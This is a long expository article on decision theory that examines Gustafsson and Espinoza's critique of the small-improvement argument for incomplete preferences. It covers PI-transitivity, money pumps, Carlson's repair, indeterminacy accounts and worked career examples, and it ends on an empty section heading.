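# Gustafsson and Espinoza's Critique of the Small-Improvement Argument for Incomplete Preferences

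## The small-improvement argument and what it is meant to prove

In decision theory, the small-improvement argument is meant to show that a rational agent may prefer neither of two options without ranking them as equal. In *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010), Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza claim that the argument fails because, although there may be reasons to believe each premise, those reasons conflict and so do not support believing all the premises together. This claim is weaker than saying that any premise is false. In the abstract of his thesis *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, which contains the same essay, Gustafsson writes that we have been given no reason to believe the conjunction of the premises.

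### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent comparing two options, x and y, strictly prefers x to y (written x P y) when it ranks x above y. It is indifferent between them (x I y) when it ranks them as exactly equal. It has a preferential gap between them (x # y) when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

Strict preference, indifference and gaps can all be defined in terms of weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y if it ranks x at least as high as y. It strictly prefers x to y if it weakly prefers x to y but not y to x. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a gap if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

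A preferential gap looks a lot like indifference in an agent's behavior. In both cases, an agent who has to choose between x and y will pick one of them, perhaps at random. The difference only appears in what the agent does when the options change slightly.

Preferences are complete if, for any x and y, either x P y, or y P x, or x I y. There is a gap when none of these holds. Gustafsson and Espinoza use the name "comparability" for the claim that rationality requires an agent's preferences to be complete. Nobody doubts that actual people sometimes have gaps, but a gap refutes comparability only if the agent who has it is making no mistake.

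People insist on completeness mostly because it is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, every option has a number, its utility, and the agent should pick the option whose average utility, weighted by probability, is highest. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so an agent with a single utility function must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its treatment of preference logic, says that most applications take completeness for granted, but that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them.

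Completeness is part of the first postulate in Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which contains one of the classic forms of the theory. The postulate says that preferences form a "simple ordering", which means that they are complete and transitive. It follows that every finite menu contains an option that the agent ranks at least as high as every other. If preferences are incomplete, a menu may instead contain several options that the agent cannot rank against each other, with nothing on the menu preferred to any of them. Savage considered letting some pairs be incomparable, and granted that this would fit the indecision that people are reluctant to call indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", but thought only a serious attempt could settle the question.

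### The argument, line by line

The argument starts from a hard case, in which neither of two options seems better and a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. The usual example is a choice of career. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz described in 1986 a person choosing between success as a lawyer and success as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang's 2002 version replaces the clarinettist with a philosopher and gives the improvement a monetary value. Raleigh quotes it in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* before setting out the argument's logic.

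A career in corporate law and a career in philosophy can be described in such a way that neither seems the better career. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary clearly makes the legal career better than it was, but Chang thinks it need not make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good to begin with, the extra money should have made the legal career better than the philosophical one. So if Chang is right that it doesn't, the two careers were not equally good.

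Here a is the legal career, a+ is the same career with the extra $1,000, and b is the philosophical career. The reasoning in terms of preferences goes as follows.

1. The agent prefers neither a to b nor b to a: not (a P b), and not (b P a).
2. The agent prefers a+ to a: a+ P a.
3. The agent does not prefer a+ to b: not (a+ P b).
4. If the agent prefers a+ to a and is indifferent between a and b, then it prefers a+ to b: if a+ P a and a I b, then a+ P b.
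5. From 3 and 4, it is not the case that both a+ P a and a I b.
6. From 2 and 5, the agent is not indifferent between a and b: not (a I b).
7. From 1 and 6, the agent has a preferential gap between a and b: a # b.

Lines 1 to 3 describe the hard case. Line 4 instead applies a general principle, PI-transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z must also prefer x to z. Only this step connects the agent's attitude to a and b with its attitude to a+ and b. Without it, an agent could fit the description of the hard case and still be indifferent between a and b. For example, it could prefer a+ to a, but be indifferent between a and b and between a+ and b. These preferences are complete but intransitive.

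van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that the dependence is exact. For any three options that fit lines 1 to 3, the agent has a gap between a and b if and only if its preferences over those three options satisfy PI-transitivity. One half of the proof is the derivation above. The other half is almost trivial: if the agent has a gap between a and b, then it never both prefers one thing to a second and ranks that second thing equal to a different third, so there is nothing for PI-transitivity to rule out. (Some philosophers say that the argument can do without transitivity, which Raleigh disputes.)

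PI-transitivity follows from the more familiar axiom that weak preference is transitive. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y and ranks y and z equally. Then it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, so by transitivity it ranks x at least as high as z. If it also ranked z at least as high as x, then, since it ranks y at least as high as z, it would have to rank y at least as high as x. That contradicts its strict preference for x over y, so it strictly prefers x to z.

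The hard case conflicts with expected utility theory because no assignment of utilities to the three careers fits the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers neither a nor b, they must have the same utility. The improved career a+ must have a higher utility than a, and therefore a higher utility than b. But then the agent should prefer a+ to b, and it does not.

The argument so far bears on comparability only if we add two claims about rationality. The first is that a rational agent may have the attitudes in lines 1 to 3 all at the same time. The second is that PI-transitivity is a rationality requirement, a condition that an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to count as rational. The careers example is meant to support the first claim, but the second needs separate support.

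### From Savage's bonus to Chang's careers

The idea of slightly improving one option goes back to Savage, who used it for nearly the opposite purpose. He wanted to distinguish indifference from preference by observing decisions, and objected to relying on introspection. He suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the two options. A person who regards them as equivalent will presumably choose the one with the bonus. Savage was not fully satisfied with this as a definition, since whoever runs the test must already know what counts as a small bonus for that person.

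Savage used the test to identify indifference within a theory that assumed preferences are complete. In the small-improvement argument, someone who has no preference between two options fails the same test, because adding a small bonus to one option still doesn't make them prefer it. If passing the test is a mark of indifference, this failure suggests that the person was never indifferent.

Sources differ on who first turned the test into an argument. Raleigh credits Ronald de Sousa in 1974, while the Stanford Encyclopedia lists an earlier version by R. Duncan Luce in 1958, which Luce attributed to Howard Raiffa. De Sousa's example, in the passage Raleigh quotes, is a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. The axioms imply that she must then prefer $1,500 to her virtue as strongly as she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue.

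De Sousa saw two ways to describe her. One can keep treating her lack of preference as equality, so that her virtue is equal to $1,000 and also to $1,500, but then her indifference is intransitive, because she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. Or one can say that virtue and the money are incomparable for her, as de Sousa preferred to. An extra $500 is not all that small, but the argument only needs a definite improvement on a that is still not preferred to b, which is easier to believe when the improvement is small.

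Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz all proposed versions of the small-improvement argument in the mid-1980s. In Parfit's version, two poets and a novelist are candidates for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, and the first is neither better nor worse than the novelist, but it need not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Chang named the argument and, as Raleigh reports, called it the strongest existing argument for incomparability.

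Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, because they may be "on a par", which is a fourth relation. If so, the small-improvement argument rules out the three familiar relations (better, worse and equally good) but leaves open whether the options are comparable in another way.

### Preferences and values

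Raz, Parfit and Chang were mostly writing about value, such as whether one career is better than another, while de Sousa was writing about what somebody prefers. The two versions of the argument have the same logical form, with "better than" in place of "prefers" and "equally good" in place of "is indifferent between". But the preference version challenges an axiom of decision theory, while the value version challenges a common assumption about moral deliberation, which Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, describes as the assumption that the alternatives in a choice must be evaluatively comparable.

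Gustafsson and Espinoza acknowledge both versions and treat them as closely related. In a passage that Raleigh quotes, they cite the received view that there is a close connection between judgements of value and the preferences that rationality requires. They also mention two popular accounts of goodness that would make the connection even closer. On a fitting-attitudes account, to be good is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude, so x is better than y when one ought to prefer x to y. On a buck-passing account, to be good is to have other features that give people reasons to favour the thing that has them. On either account, one can spell out claims about what is better as claims about what to prefer.

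The preference version of the argument bears directly on completeness as an axiom about preferences, but a success for the value version would not automatically overturn that axiom. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's fitting-attitudes account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two options are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one to the other. Law and philosophy could therefore be on a par even if every rational person had a definite preference, some for law and some for philosophy. Neither career would then be better than the other, nor would they be equally good, yet nobody would have a preferential gap.

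Whether the argument works also depends on what a preference is. Raleigh points out that economists commonly equate preference with actual choice, whereas others mean a hypothetical choice or a mental state that explains choices. If preference is actual choice, the person who takes the legal job thereby prefers it, and line 1 is false. The argument makes more sense if a preference is an attitude, or a disposition that shows itself over many possible choices, because then an agent can take one of two options without ranking it above the other.

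### A model with two criteria

A toy model illustrates how the premises can all be true together. Each career gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of two criteria, say income and intellectual interest, with a = (8,3), a+ = (9,3) and b = (3,8). The agent prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. It is indifferent only between options with identical scores. The table compares this agent with one that adds up the two scores.

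| Pair | Agent that compares criterion by criterion | Agent that adds the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | Gap: a wins on income, b on interest | Indifferent, 11 to 11 |
| a+ and a | Prefers a+ | Prefers a+, 12 to 11 |
| a+ and b | Gap: a+ wins on income, b on interest | Prefers a+, 12 to 11 |

The adding agent behaves as Savage's test predicts. It is indifferent between a and b, and one extra point of income makes it prefer the improved option. Line 3 of the argument is false of this agent, whose preferences are complete.

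All the premises are true of the agent that compares criterion by criterion. It prefers neither a to b nor b to a, it prefers a+ to a, and it does not prefer a+ to b. Its weak preferences are also transitive, because if x scores at least as high as y on both criteria, and y at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z on both. PI-transitivity follows from that, and is almost trivial here, since options that the agent ranks equal have the same scores. But completeness fails for a and b, and for a+ and b.

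The model is cruder than the careers case in one respect. Its agent would never prefer the legal career to the philosophical one, however high the salary, because no amount of income makes up for a lower score on interest. Most people presumably would if the salary were high enough. This does not affect the logic, since a single case in which all the premises hold is enough to show that they are consistent. The model also does not show that the agent is rational. A defender of completeness can still insist that a rational agent would have settled on some rate of exchange between income and interest, as the adding agent has. But the model does rule out the simplest objection, that the premises are inconsistent, so any conflict of the kind Gustafsson and Espinoza allege must lie in the reasons for believing the premises.

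## How Gustafsson and Espinoza argue that the reasons for the premises conflict

Someone can have a reason to believe each of two consistent claims and still have no reason to believe both. Suppose Ben hears on the radio that a bridge is closed. He also knows that Anna is driving to a meeting by the shortest route, which crosses that bridge. Her taking the shortest route is a reason to think she will be on time. The bridge could be closed and Anna could still be on time, since she may have left very early. But once Ben accepts that the bridge is closed, her choice of route no longer gives him a reason to expect her on time. Gustafsson and Espinoza think that the reasons for the premises of the small-improvement argument conflict in a similar way.

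Gustafsson reprinted their paper in a doctoral thesis, *Preference and Choice* (2011). The paper opens with the small-improvement argument, spends about a page on "Assumption of other conjuncts" and about five on "Reasons to believe (2) under the assumption that (1)", and then concludes. The earlier thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, has the same four headings. One can reconstruct most of the reasoning from these headings, the abstract and a companion paper on money pumps that Gustafsson also published in 2010, although some steps may differ from the original.

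### The two premises and the inconsistent triad

The numbers in the headings most likely stand for the two claims about rationality that the argument needs:

- (1) A rational agent may have hard-case preferences. That is, it may prefer neither a nor b, prefer a+ to a, and not prefer a+ to b.
- (2) PI-transitivity is a rationality requirement.

Erik Carlson's reply, *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), also treats the critique as one about two main premises. And Raleigh reports that Gustafsson and Espinoza describe an inconsistent triad, made up of these two claims and comparability:

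- (3) Completeness is a rationality requirement.

If all three were true, a rational agent could have hard-case preferences. But completeness would require the agent to be indifferent between a and b, and PI-transitivity would then require it to prefer a+ to b, which hard-case preferences rule out.

Giving up any one of the three claims removes the contradiction. Defenders of the small-improvement argument give up (3). An orthodox decision theorist will want to give up (1), as Donald Regan did in 1989. In Raleigh's summary, Regan held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all the hard-case judgements at once, and should judge only that she is uncertain how the options compare. One could also give up (2) and accept intransitive indifference, which de Sousa considered but did not adopt.

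We can't tell from the triad which claim to reject. For the small-improvement argument to count against (3), we need reasons to accept (1) and (2) together.

### Why support for each premise is not enough

Reasons can support each of two claims without supporting the two together. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from ten balls numbered 1 to 10. The probability that the number is 6 or lower is 0.6, and so is the probability that it is 5 or higher. Each claim is more likely to be true than false, but both are true only if the number is 5 or 6, which has a probability of 0.2.

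The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given* the first. Of the six balls numbered 6 or lower, only two are numbered 5 or higher, so the probability of both claims is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The calculation doesn't use the second claim's own probability of 0.6. For two claims that each have probability 0.6, 0.2 is the lowest possible probability that both are true. If the claims were independent, it would be 0.36, and if each were true exactly when the other was, it would be 0.6.

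Gustafsson and Espinoza's point is about reasons and doesn't depend on assigning probabilities to claims about rationality. But the same structure explains the heading "Assumption of other conjuncts". Anyone who argues from (1) and (2) together needs a reason to believe (2) on the supposition that (1) is true. A reason for (2) that disappears under this supposition doesn't help them, even if it convinces somebody who has not yet thought about hard cases.

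For example, expected utility theory gives a reason to accept PI-transitivity, which follows if a rational agent's preferences always match the utilities of its options. But no assignment of utilities fits hard-case preferences, so anyone who accepts (1) has to give up the claim that rational preferences always match utilities. PI-transitivity might still be a requirement, but it needs a different justification.

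### A money pump that the agent is free to refuse

The standard support for transitivity is the money-pump argument, which Raleigh traces to Frank Ramsey in 1928. A money pump is a series of trades, each allowed by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free. In the classic version, an agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If it starts with x, it will pay a dollar to swap x for z, another to swap z for y, and a third to swap y for x. It then has x again and is three dollars poorer.

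Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, distinguishes the claim that such an agent is open to exploitation from the claim that it is therefore irrational, and notes that philosophers have disputed both. Even if both claims are true, the classic money pump works only on a cycle of strict preferences. An agent that prefers a+ to a, but is indifferent between a and b and between b and a+, violates PI-transitivity without having such a cycle.

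Gustafsson and Espinoza describe how an agent like this can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose it has an offer of the improved legal career, a+, which pays an extra $1,000. It is then offered the philosophical career, b, in exchange. The agent is indifferent between the two, so it may accept. It then gets the chance to exchange b for the ordinary legal career, a, and again it may accept. But it prefers a+ to a, so it will pay, say, $100 to exchange a for a+. It ends up with the offer it started with and $100 less.

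This money pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the first two trades but don't require them. The classic pump is forcing, because the agent would have to act against its preferences to refuse any trade. So the non-forcing pump supports PI-transitivity only if we assume that it is irrational even to have preferences that permit such a loss.

Consider an agent that has preferential gaps where the previous one was indifferent. It prefers a+ to a, but has a gap between a and b, and another between b and a+. It may exchange a+ for b and then b for a, since in neither case does it prefer what it gives up to what it gets. It will then pay $100 to get a+ back. It loses as much as the indifferent agent did, and it was equally free to refuse the first two exchanges.

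The pump works on anyone with hard-case preferences, whether they are indifferent or have gaps. It requires only that the agent prefers a+ to a, doesn't prefer a+ to b, and doesn't prefer b to a, all of which are part of (1). So if it is irrational to be open to a non-forcing pump, (1) is false. If (1) is true, a rational agent can be open to such a pump, so the pump can't show that the indifferent agent is irrational. Either way, the pump doesn't support holding (1) and (2) together, which is the clearest conflict between the reasons for the two premises.

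Money pumps have also been used to argue for completeness. Raleigh refers to discussions by Chang, John Broome and Martin Peterson, and credits Gustafsson with the objection that these pumps show at most that an agent with incomplete preferences may make the losing trades, not that it has to. This objection defends incomplete preferences, but it defends intransitive indifference against the non-forcing pump equally well.

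An agent can take more care when it trades across a gap, for example by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. If it has given up a+, it will then refuse to exchange b for a. But an indifferent agent could adopt the same rule and would be just as safe. A defender of the argument who wants to condemn only the indifferent agent would have to explain why that agent cannot adopt the rule too.

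### Forcing the trades

The defender needs a money pump that works against the indifferent agent but not against the one with preferential gaps. In his companion paper, *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*, Gustafsson looks for a way to pump agents that violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. The paper's sections cover a small-bonus approach, a multi-dimensional approach and a dominance approach.

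The small-bonus approach uses the idea behind Savage's test. We offer b and a dollar for a+, instead of b alone. An agent that is indifferent between a+ and b will presumably prefer b and a dollar to a+. We can then add another dollar when we offer a, and finally charge $100 for the return to a+. The agent prefers to make every trade, so the pump is forcing.

But this assumes that a dollar is enough to turn indifference into preference. The agent prefers b with a dollar to b alone, and is indifferent between b alone and a+. To conclude that it prefers b with a dollar to a+, we have to apply PI-transitivity. The money pump was supposed to support this principle by exploiting an agent that violates it, so we can't assume that the agent satisfies it.

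Mongin called Gustafsson's own solution the most interesting attempt so far to extend the money-pump argument to intransitivities of this kind. Gustafsson replaces the three options with three lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them. According to this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another if the first has an outcome at least as good in every case and better in at least one.

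The careers can illustrate how such a pump might work. Suppose someone will draw a red, green or blue ball, and three lottery tickets give the following careers depending on the ball's color.

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a+ | a | b |
| Y | a | b | a+ |
| Z | b | a+ | a |

The agent that prefers a+ to a and is indifferent between b and each of them would rather have X than Y if the ball is red, because X gives it a+ and Y gives it a. If the ball is green or blue, it is indifferent between what the two tickets give. So by dominance it should prefer X to Y. In the same way, it should prefer Y to Z, because Y is better if the ball is blue and equal otherwise, and Z to X, because Z is better if the ball is green and equal otherwise.

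This is a cycle of strict preferences, so the classic money pump works without assuming that a small bonus breaks indifference. An agent that has X will pay a small fee to swap it for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to get X back.

With the gapped agent, the construction fails at the first comparison. X is still better than Y if the ball is red, but if it is green, the agent has to compare a with b and ranks neither at least as high as the other. The dominance principle therefore doesn't apply, and there is no cycle to exploit.

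The pump doesn't work against every agent that violates PI-transitivity, though it seems to be what the small-improvement argument needed. An agent that prefers a+ to a and is indifferent between a and b violates the principle unless it prefers a+ to b. If it is indifferent between a+ and b, or prefers b to a+, the three tickets produce a cycle. But if it has a gap between a+ and b, it has no ranking of what X and Y give when the ball is blue, so dominance again doesn't apply.

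The dominance pump supports PI-transitivity in general only if one assumes completeness, which excludes this remaining case. Raleigh makes the same point about money-pump arguments for transitivity in general. The assumption is harmless for someone who already accepts completeness. But by the inconsistent triad, (1) and completeness together imply that PI-transitivity is *not* a requirement. So someone who supposes that (1) is true can't use completeness to argue for (2).

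This conflict seems less damaging than the one over non-forcing pumps. The only agent that escapes the three tickets despite violating PI-transitivity has a gap between a+ and b, so its preferences are already incomplete. This counts against (2) as stated, but it is little help to someone who believes (3). It suggests that the argument might work with slightly different premises, and Carlson's reply claims that modifying one of them avoids the conflict.

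### Reasons that don't involve money pumps

Some philosophers reject money-pump arguments altogether. Raleigh cites Robert Nozick, Paul Anand and Arif Ahmed for the view that an agent who foresees the pump can rationally refuse a trade, even though it prefers what it would get. If they are right, the non-forcing pump doesn't threaten (1). But then money pumps don't support (2) either, and a defender of the small-improvement argument needs another reason to accept (2).

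The critique therefore depends on how well it surveys the reasons for PI-transitivity. Raleigh takes one candidate reason from a 2017 paper by Chang, the principle that if two items are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If a+ is better than a, and a and b are equally good, we can replace a with b and conclude that a+ is better than b. The version for preferences, with indifference in place of equal goodness, gives PI-transitivity. The principle doesn't assume completeness, and it doesn't count against hard-case preferences, since one can say that a and b were never equal. So this reason still seems to hold if we suppose that (1) is true.

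The substitution principle is so close to PI-transitivity that it may not provide much independent support. Raleigh calls this kind of substitution "a very substantial, non-logical assumption", and someone who thinks that rational indifference can be intransitive will reject it.

One could avoid this by making the principle true by definition, so that an agent only counts as indifferent between two options if it treats them as interchangeable in every comparison. Completeness would then be the much stronger claim that an agent with no preference between two options must treat them as interchangeable in every comparison. Hard-case preferences violate that claim, because the agent prefers a+ to a but not to b. So (1) would refute completeness by itself, and the whole dispute would be about whether hard-case preferences are rational.

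### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if the critique succeeds, both premises may be true. An agent that compares careers criterion by criterion has hard-case preferences and satisfies PI-transitivity, and the critique does not rule out that such an agent is perfectly rational.

It also does not follow that rationality requires completeness. The small-improvement argument would give us no reason to reject completeness, but we would still need a reason to accept it. Gustafsson later tried to provide one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends completeness with a money-pump argument.

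## Replies, repairs and other diagnoses

Erik Carlson replied to Gustafsson and Espinoza in the next issue of the same journal with *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, which argues that modifying one of the two main premises avoids the conflict. PI-transitivity is the natural one to change, because the dominance pump with three lottery tickets supports nearly all of it. The repair below weakens that premise as little as possible, though Carlson's wording may differ.

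### Weakening PI-transitivity

Since the only violators of PI-transitivity that escape the three tickets have a gap between x and z, we can weaken the principle to allow the gap:

*Weak PI-transitivity:* if x P y and y I z, then x P z or x # z.

In other words, if such an agent ranks x against z at all, it must rank x higher. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The agent has hard-case preferences.
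2. Suppose it has no gap between a and b. Then a I b.
3. By weak PI-transitivity, a+ P b or a+ # b.
4. The hard case excludes a+ P b, so a+ # b.
5. So the agent has a gap between a and b, or else between a+ and b.

We no longer know which pair the agent fails to rank. This matters to someone like Chang, who wants to say that two particular careers are on a par. But comparability is false if a rational agent can fail to rank even one pair, whichever pair it is.

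van Hees and colleagues prove a result of this kind using a condition called Suzumura consistency. It says that if a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y, the agent does not strictly prefer y to x. They show that an agent in a hard case has a gap somewhere among the three options if and only if its preferences over them are Suzumura consistent. In a hard case, this condition and weak PI-transitivity rule out the same preferences, as one can check by listing the six ways to complete the case.

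| a and b | a+ and b | PI-transitivity | Weak PI-transitivity | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Indifferent | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| Indifferent | Prefers b | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| Indifferent | Gap | Violated | Satisfied | No |
| Gap | Indifferent | Satisfied | Satisfied | No |
| Gap | Prefers b | Satisfied | Satisfied | No |
| Gap | Gap | Satisfied | Satisfied | No |

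The weaker principle seems to pass the test in the 2010 paper, which requires a reason to believe the principle on the supposition that a rational agent may have hard-case preferences. The dominance pump looks like such a reason. It works against both kinds of agent that violate the weaker principle, it forces every trade, and it no longer requires assuming completeness. It also doesn't work against the agents with gaps, so it doesn't count against the hard case itself.

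Someone who defends intransitive indifference can still object to the dominance principle. If the three balls are equally likely, each ticket gives a one-third chance of a+, a one-third chance of a and a one-third chance of b. An agent that cares only about its chances of getting each career should therefore be indifferent between the tickets, and it will not pay to swap them. Dominance never conflicts with this rule about chances if weak preferences are transitive, but the two do conflict for the agent with intransitive indifference, which has to give one up. So the repair avoids the conflict between the premises only for people who would keep dominance.

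### Turning the argument around

Weakening the premise does not answer an objection from Raleigh, who starts from the same hard case but assumes completeness instead of PI-transitivity. Given completeness, the agent must be indifferent between a and b. The agent prefers a+ to a but not to b, so the case is a counterexample to PI-transitivity. It is also a counterexample to the weak version, because completeness rules out a gap between a+ and b.

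Gustafsson and Espinoza had noticed the inconsistent triad, but Raleigh points out that they did not discuss arguing from completeness to the failure of PI-transitivity. They object that the reasons for the two premises undermine each other, which would be a problem even if nobody found completeness attractive. Raleigh allows that someone might have good reasons for both premises. He objects instead that completeness has its own supporters and arguments, so the small-improvement argument can persuade only people who have already decided that transitivity is safer than completeness.

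Anyone can reverse a valid argument by denying its conclusion, so the reversal is a problem only if completeness is about as plausible as transitivity. Raleigh thinks this is at least not obviously false, and lists considerations on both sides. Philosophers and economists have challenged transitivity with series of options in which each differs only slightly from the next. For example, each coffee cup in a row might contain one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbours and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the hundredth. By PI-transitivity, she must then prefer the first cup to the ninety-ninth, and so on down to the second, even though she is indifferent between the first two.

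However, I don't think this does much to support reading the careers case as intransitive indifference. The coffee drinker is indifferent because she cannot detect the difference between neighbouring cups. The person choosing a career can detect a difference of $1,000 and knows how the two jobs differ, but she lacks a way to weigh the differences.

In support of completeness, Raleigh mentions the theory of revealed preference in economics, which infers preferences from choices and usually assumes that they are complete. Isaac Levi objected that this begs the question. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue on linguistic grounds that preferences are necessarily complete, while Broome thought that the linguistic evidence supported transitivity but not completeness. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, and cites Robert Aumann's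 1962 remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. But he denies that the small-improvement argument helps show that this intuition is right.

If the 2010 critique is correct, this weighing is harder than Raleigh's discussion suggests. Some of the independent reasons for transitivity may lose their force once we accept that hard-case preferences are rational, as the non-forcing money pump does. So it isn't enough to find that these reasons outweigh those for completeness and then add the hard case.

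### Can logic replace the transitivity premise?

Neither objection would apply if the argument didn't need transitivity. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) offer a derivation that seems to avoid it. They assume that a and b are equally good and write this as a = b. In the hard case, a+ is not better than b. Replacing b with a, they get that a+ is not better than a, which contradicts the premise that a+ is better than a. So a and b are not equally good. In a footnote to *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) write that the rules of first-order logic suffice.

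Raleigh replies that the equals sign in this derivation doesn't stand for identity. We can replace one name with another by logic alone when both name the same thing, but a legal career and a philosophical career are different things even if they are equally good. Replacing one with the other requires Chang's substitution principle, which entails PI-transitivity.

Raleigh is right about this. The agent in the first row of the table above satisfies every premise of the hard case and is indifferent between a and b, so the hard case does not logically entail a gap.

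Using a different kind of small change doesn't help either. Van Hees and colleagues consider two variants of the argument, one that makes an option slightly worse and one that replaces it with something just as good. In the first, suppose the agent prefers a to a−, but does not prefer b to a−. To conclude that the agent has a gap between a and b, we need IP-transitivity, which says that if an agent is indifferent between x and y and prefers y to z, then it prefers x to z.

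To illustrate a neutral change, they describe a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam in 2009. She has no preference between the first concert and a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* at Bayreuth, but she prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If her indifference is transitive, she has a gap between the first concert and the opera, because being indifferent between those two would make her indifferent between the second concert and the opera as well.

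In each variant, the transitivity condition is necessary and sufficient for the conclusion, so anyone who uses one of these arguments against completeness must defend some form of transitivity. van Hees and colleagues also prove that an observer who knows only that an agent is in such a case can never rule out that the agent's preferences are complete and have no strict cycles. For instance, an agent with the preferences in the first row of the table ranks both a+ and b at least as high as everything else on the menu, so it has a best option.

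### Indeterminate comparisons

Gustafsson and Espinoza have each also defended a different diagnosis, that the problem is how the hard case is described. Espinoza argued in 2008 that the small-improvement argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy, which can arise because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague. Just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, there may be no fact about which of two careers is better.

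The toy model with two criteria, where a = (8,3), a+ = (9,3) and b = (3,8), can show how this works. Suppose that the agent gives income some weight w and interest the remaining weight 1 − w, but that nothing about her settles w more precisely than somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The total scores at three of the permitted weights are:

| Weight on income | a | a+ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
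| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

At every permitted weight a+ scores higher than a, so she determinately prefers a+ to a. But b scores higher than both legal careers at 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6, so it is indeterminate whether she prefers a to b, and likewise for a+ and b. To her, this would seem very much like a hard case. Yet at each weight her preferences are complete and satisfy PI-transitivity, because they match the order of the scores.

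The small-improvement argument goes wrong here because it moves from "she does not determinately prefer a to b" to "she does not prefer a to b". Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, therefore takes the argument to show only that none of the three familiar relations determinately holds. He concludes that one of them holds in every hard case, although sometimes we don't know which and sometimes it is indeterminate which.

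This objection differs from the one about conflicting reasons. If hard cases are indeterminate, they don't support the claim that a rational agent may have hard-case preferences, so it doesn't matter whether the reasons for PI-transitivity would still hold given that claim.

Two later papers take up the diagnosis. In *Indeterminacy and the Small-Improvement Argument* (2013), Gustafsson argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, but he thinks Espinoza's version of the objection, which relies on the mere possibility of indeterminacy, is unsuccessful. Edmund Tweedy Flanigan and John Halstead (2018) argue that the options in small-improvement cases are comparable if epistemicism is true, that is, if vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know.

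John Broome had made the bolder claim that indeterminacy leaves no room for real incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle", on which a is better than b if we can deny that b is better than a but can't deny that a is better than b. Suppose we gradually raise the lawyer's salary, starting from a point where the careers are truly incomparable. If the change to "law is better" is vague, then at some salary we can deny that philosophy is better but can't deny that law is. By the principle, law is already better at that salary, so it isn't a borderline case. Incomparability would therefore need a sharp boundary, which is hard to believe for something as imprecise as the value of a career.

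Gustafsson's counterexample to the principle involves two cavaliers, A and B, who are alike in every relevant respect except possibly baldness, which makes a cavalier worse. A is definitely not bald, and B is a borderline case. We can deny that B is the better cavalier, but we can't deny that A is. Yet it seems indeterminate whether A is better, because the two are equally good if B doesn't count as bald. I find this convincing, and it leaves the indeterminacy diagnosis more modest than Broome wanted, since hard cases may be indeterminate but that possibility doesn't rule out gaps.

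Gustafsson defends his view against Chang's two objections to explaining hard cases by vagueness. According to her argument from phenomenology, someone looking at a borderline bald man feels some pull towards calling him bald and some towards calling him not bald, whereas someone comparing the careers seems to have positive grounds for thinking that neither is better. According to her argument from perplexity, we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, or even by flipping a coin, but it would be inappropriate to settle in this way whether philosophy is the better career.

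Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, accepts the features that Chang finds in hard cases, but argues that they also arise in indeterminate cases where no values conflict. For example, a patient might have so little brain function that it is indeterminate whether he is alive. His family would probably not decide whether to bury him by stipulating a meaning for "alive". If Williams is right, Chang's contrast may depend more on how much is at stake than on whether the case is vague. Chang still denies that indeterminacy adequately explains all hard cases.

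Reuter and Messerli asked people whether flipping a coin is an appropriate way to choose between two options. Among people choosing a course of study, 15 of the 29 who faced a hard case said yes, as did 14 of the 25 for whom a small discount had tipped the balance. When the choice was between two countries to live in, 62 of 83 people accepted a coin flip for a one-year stay, compared with 39 of 78 for a 25-year stay. This fits the suggestion about stakes, but it is only indirect evidence against Chang. She denies that a coin can determine which career is *better*, and someone can agree with her and still use a coin to choose a career.

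### What people accept separately and together

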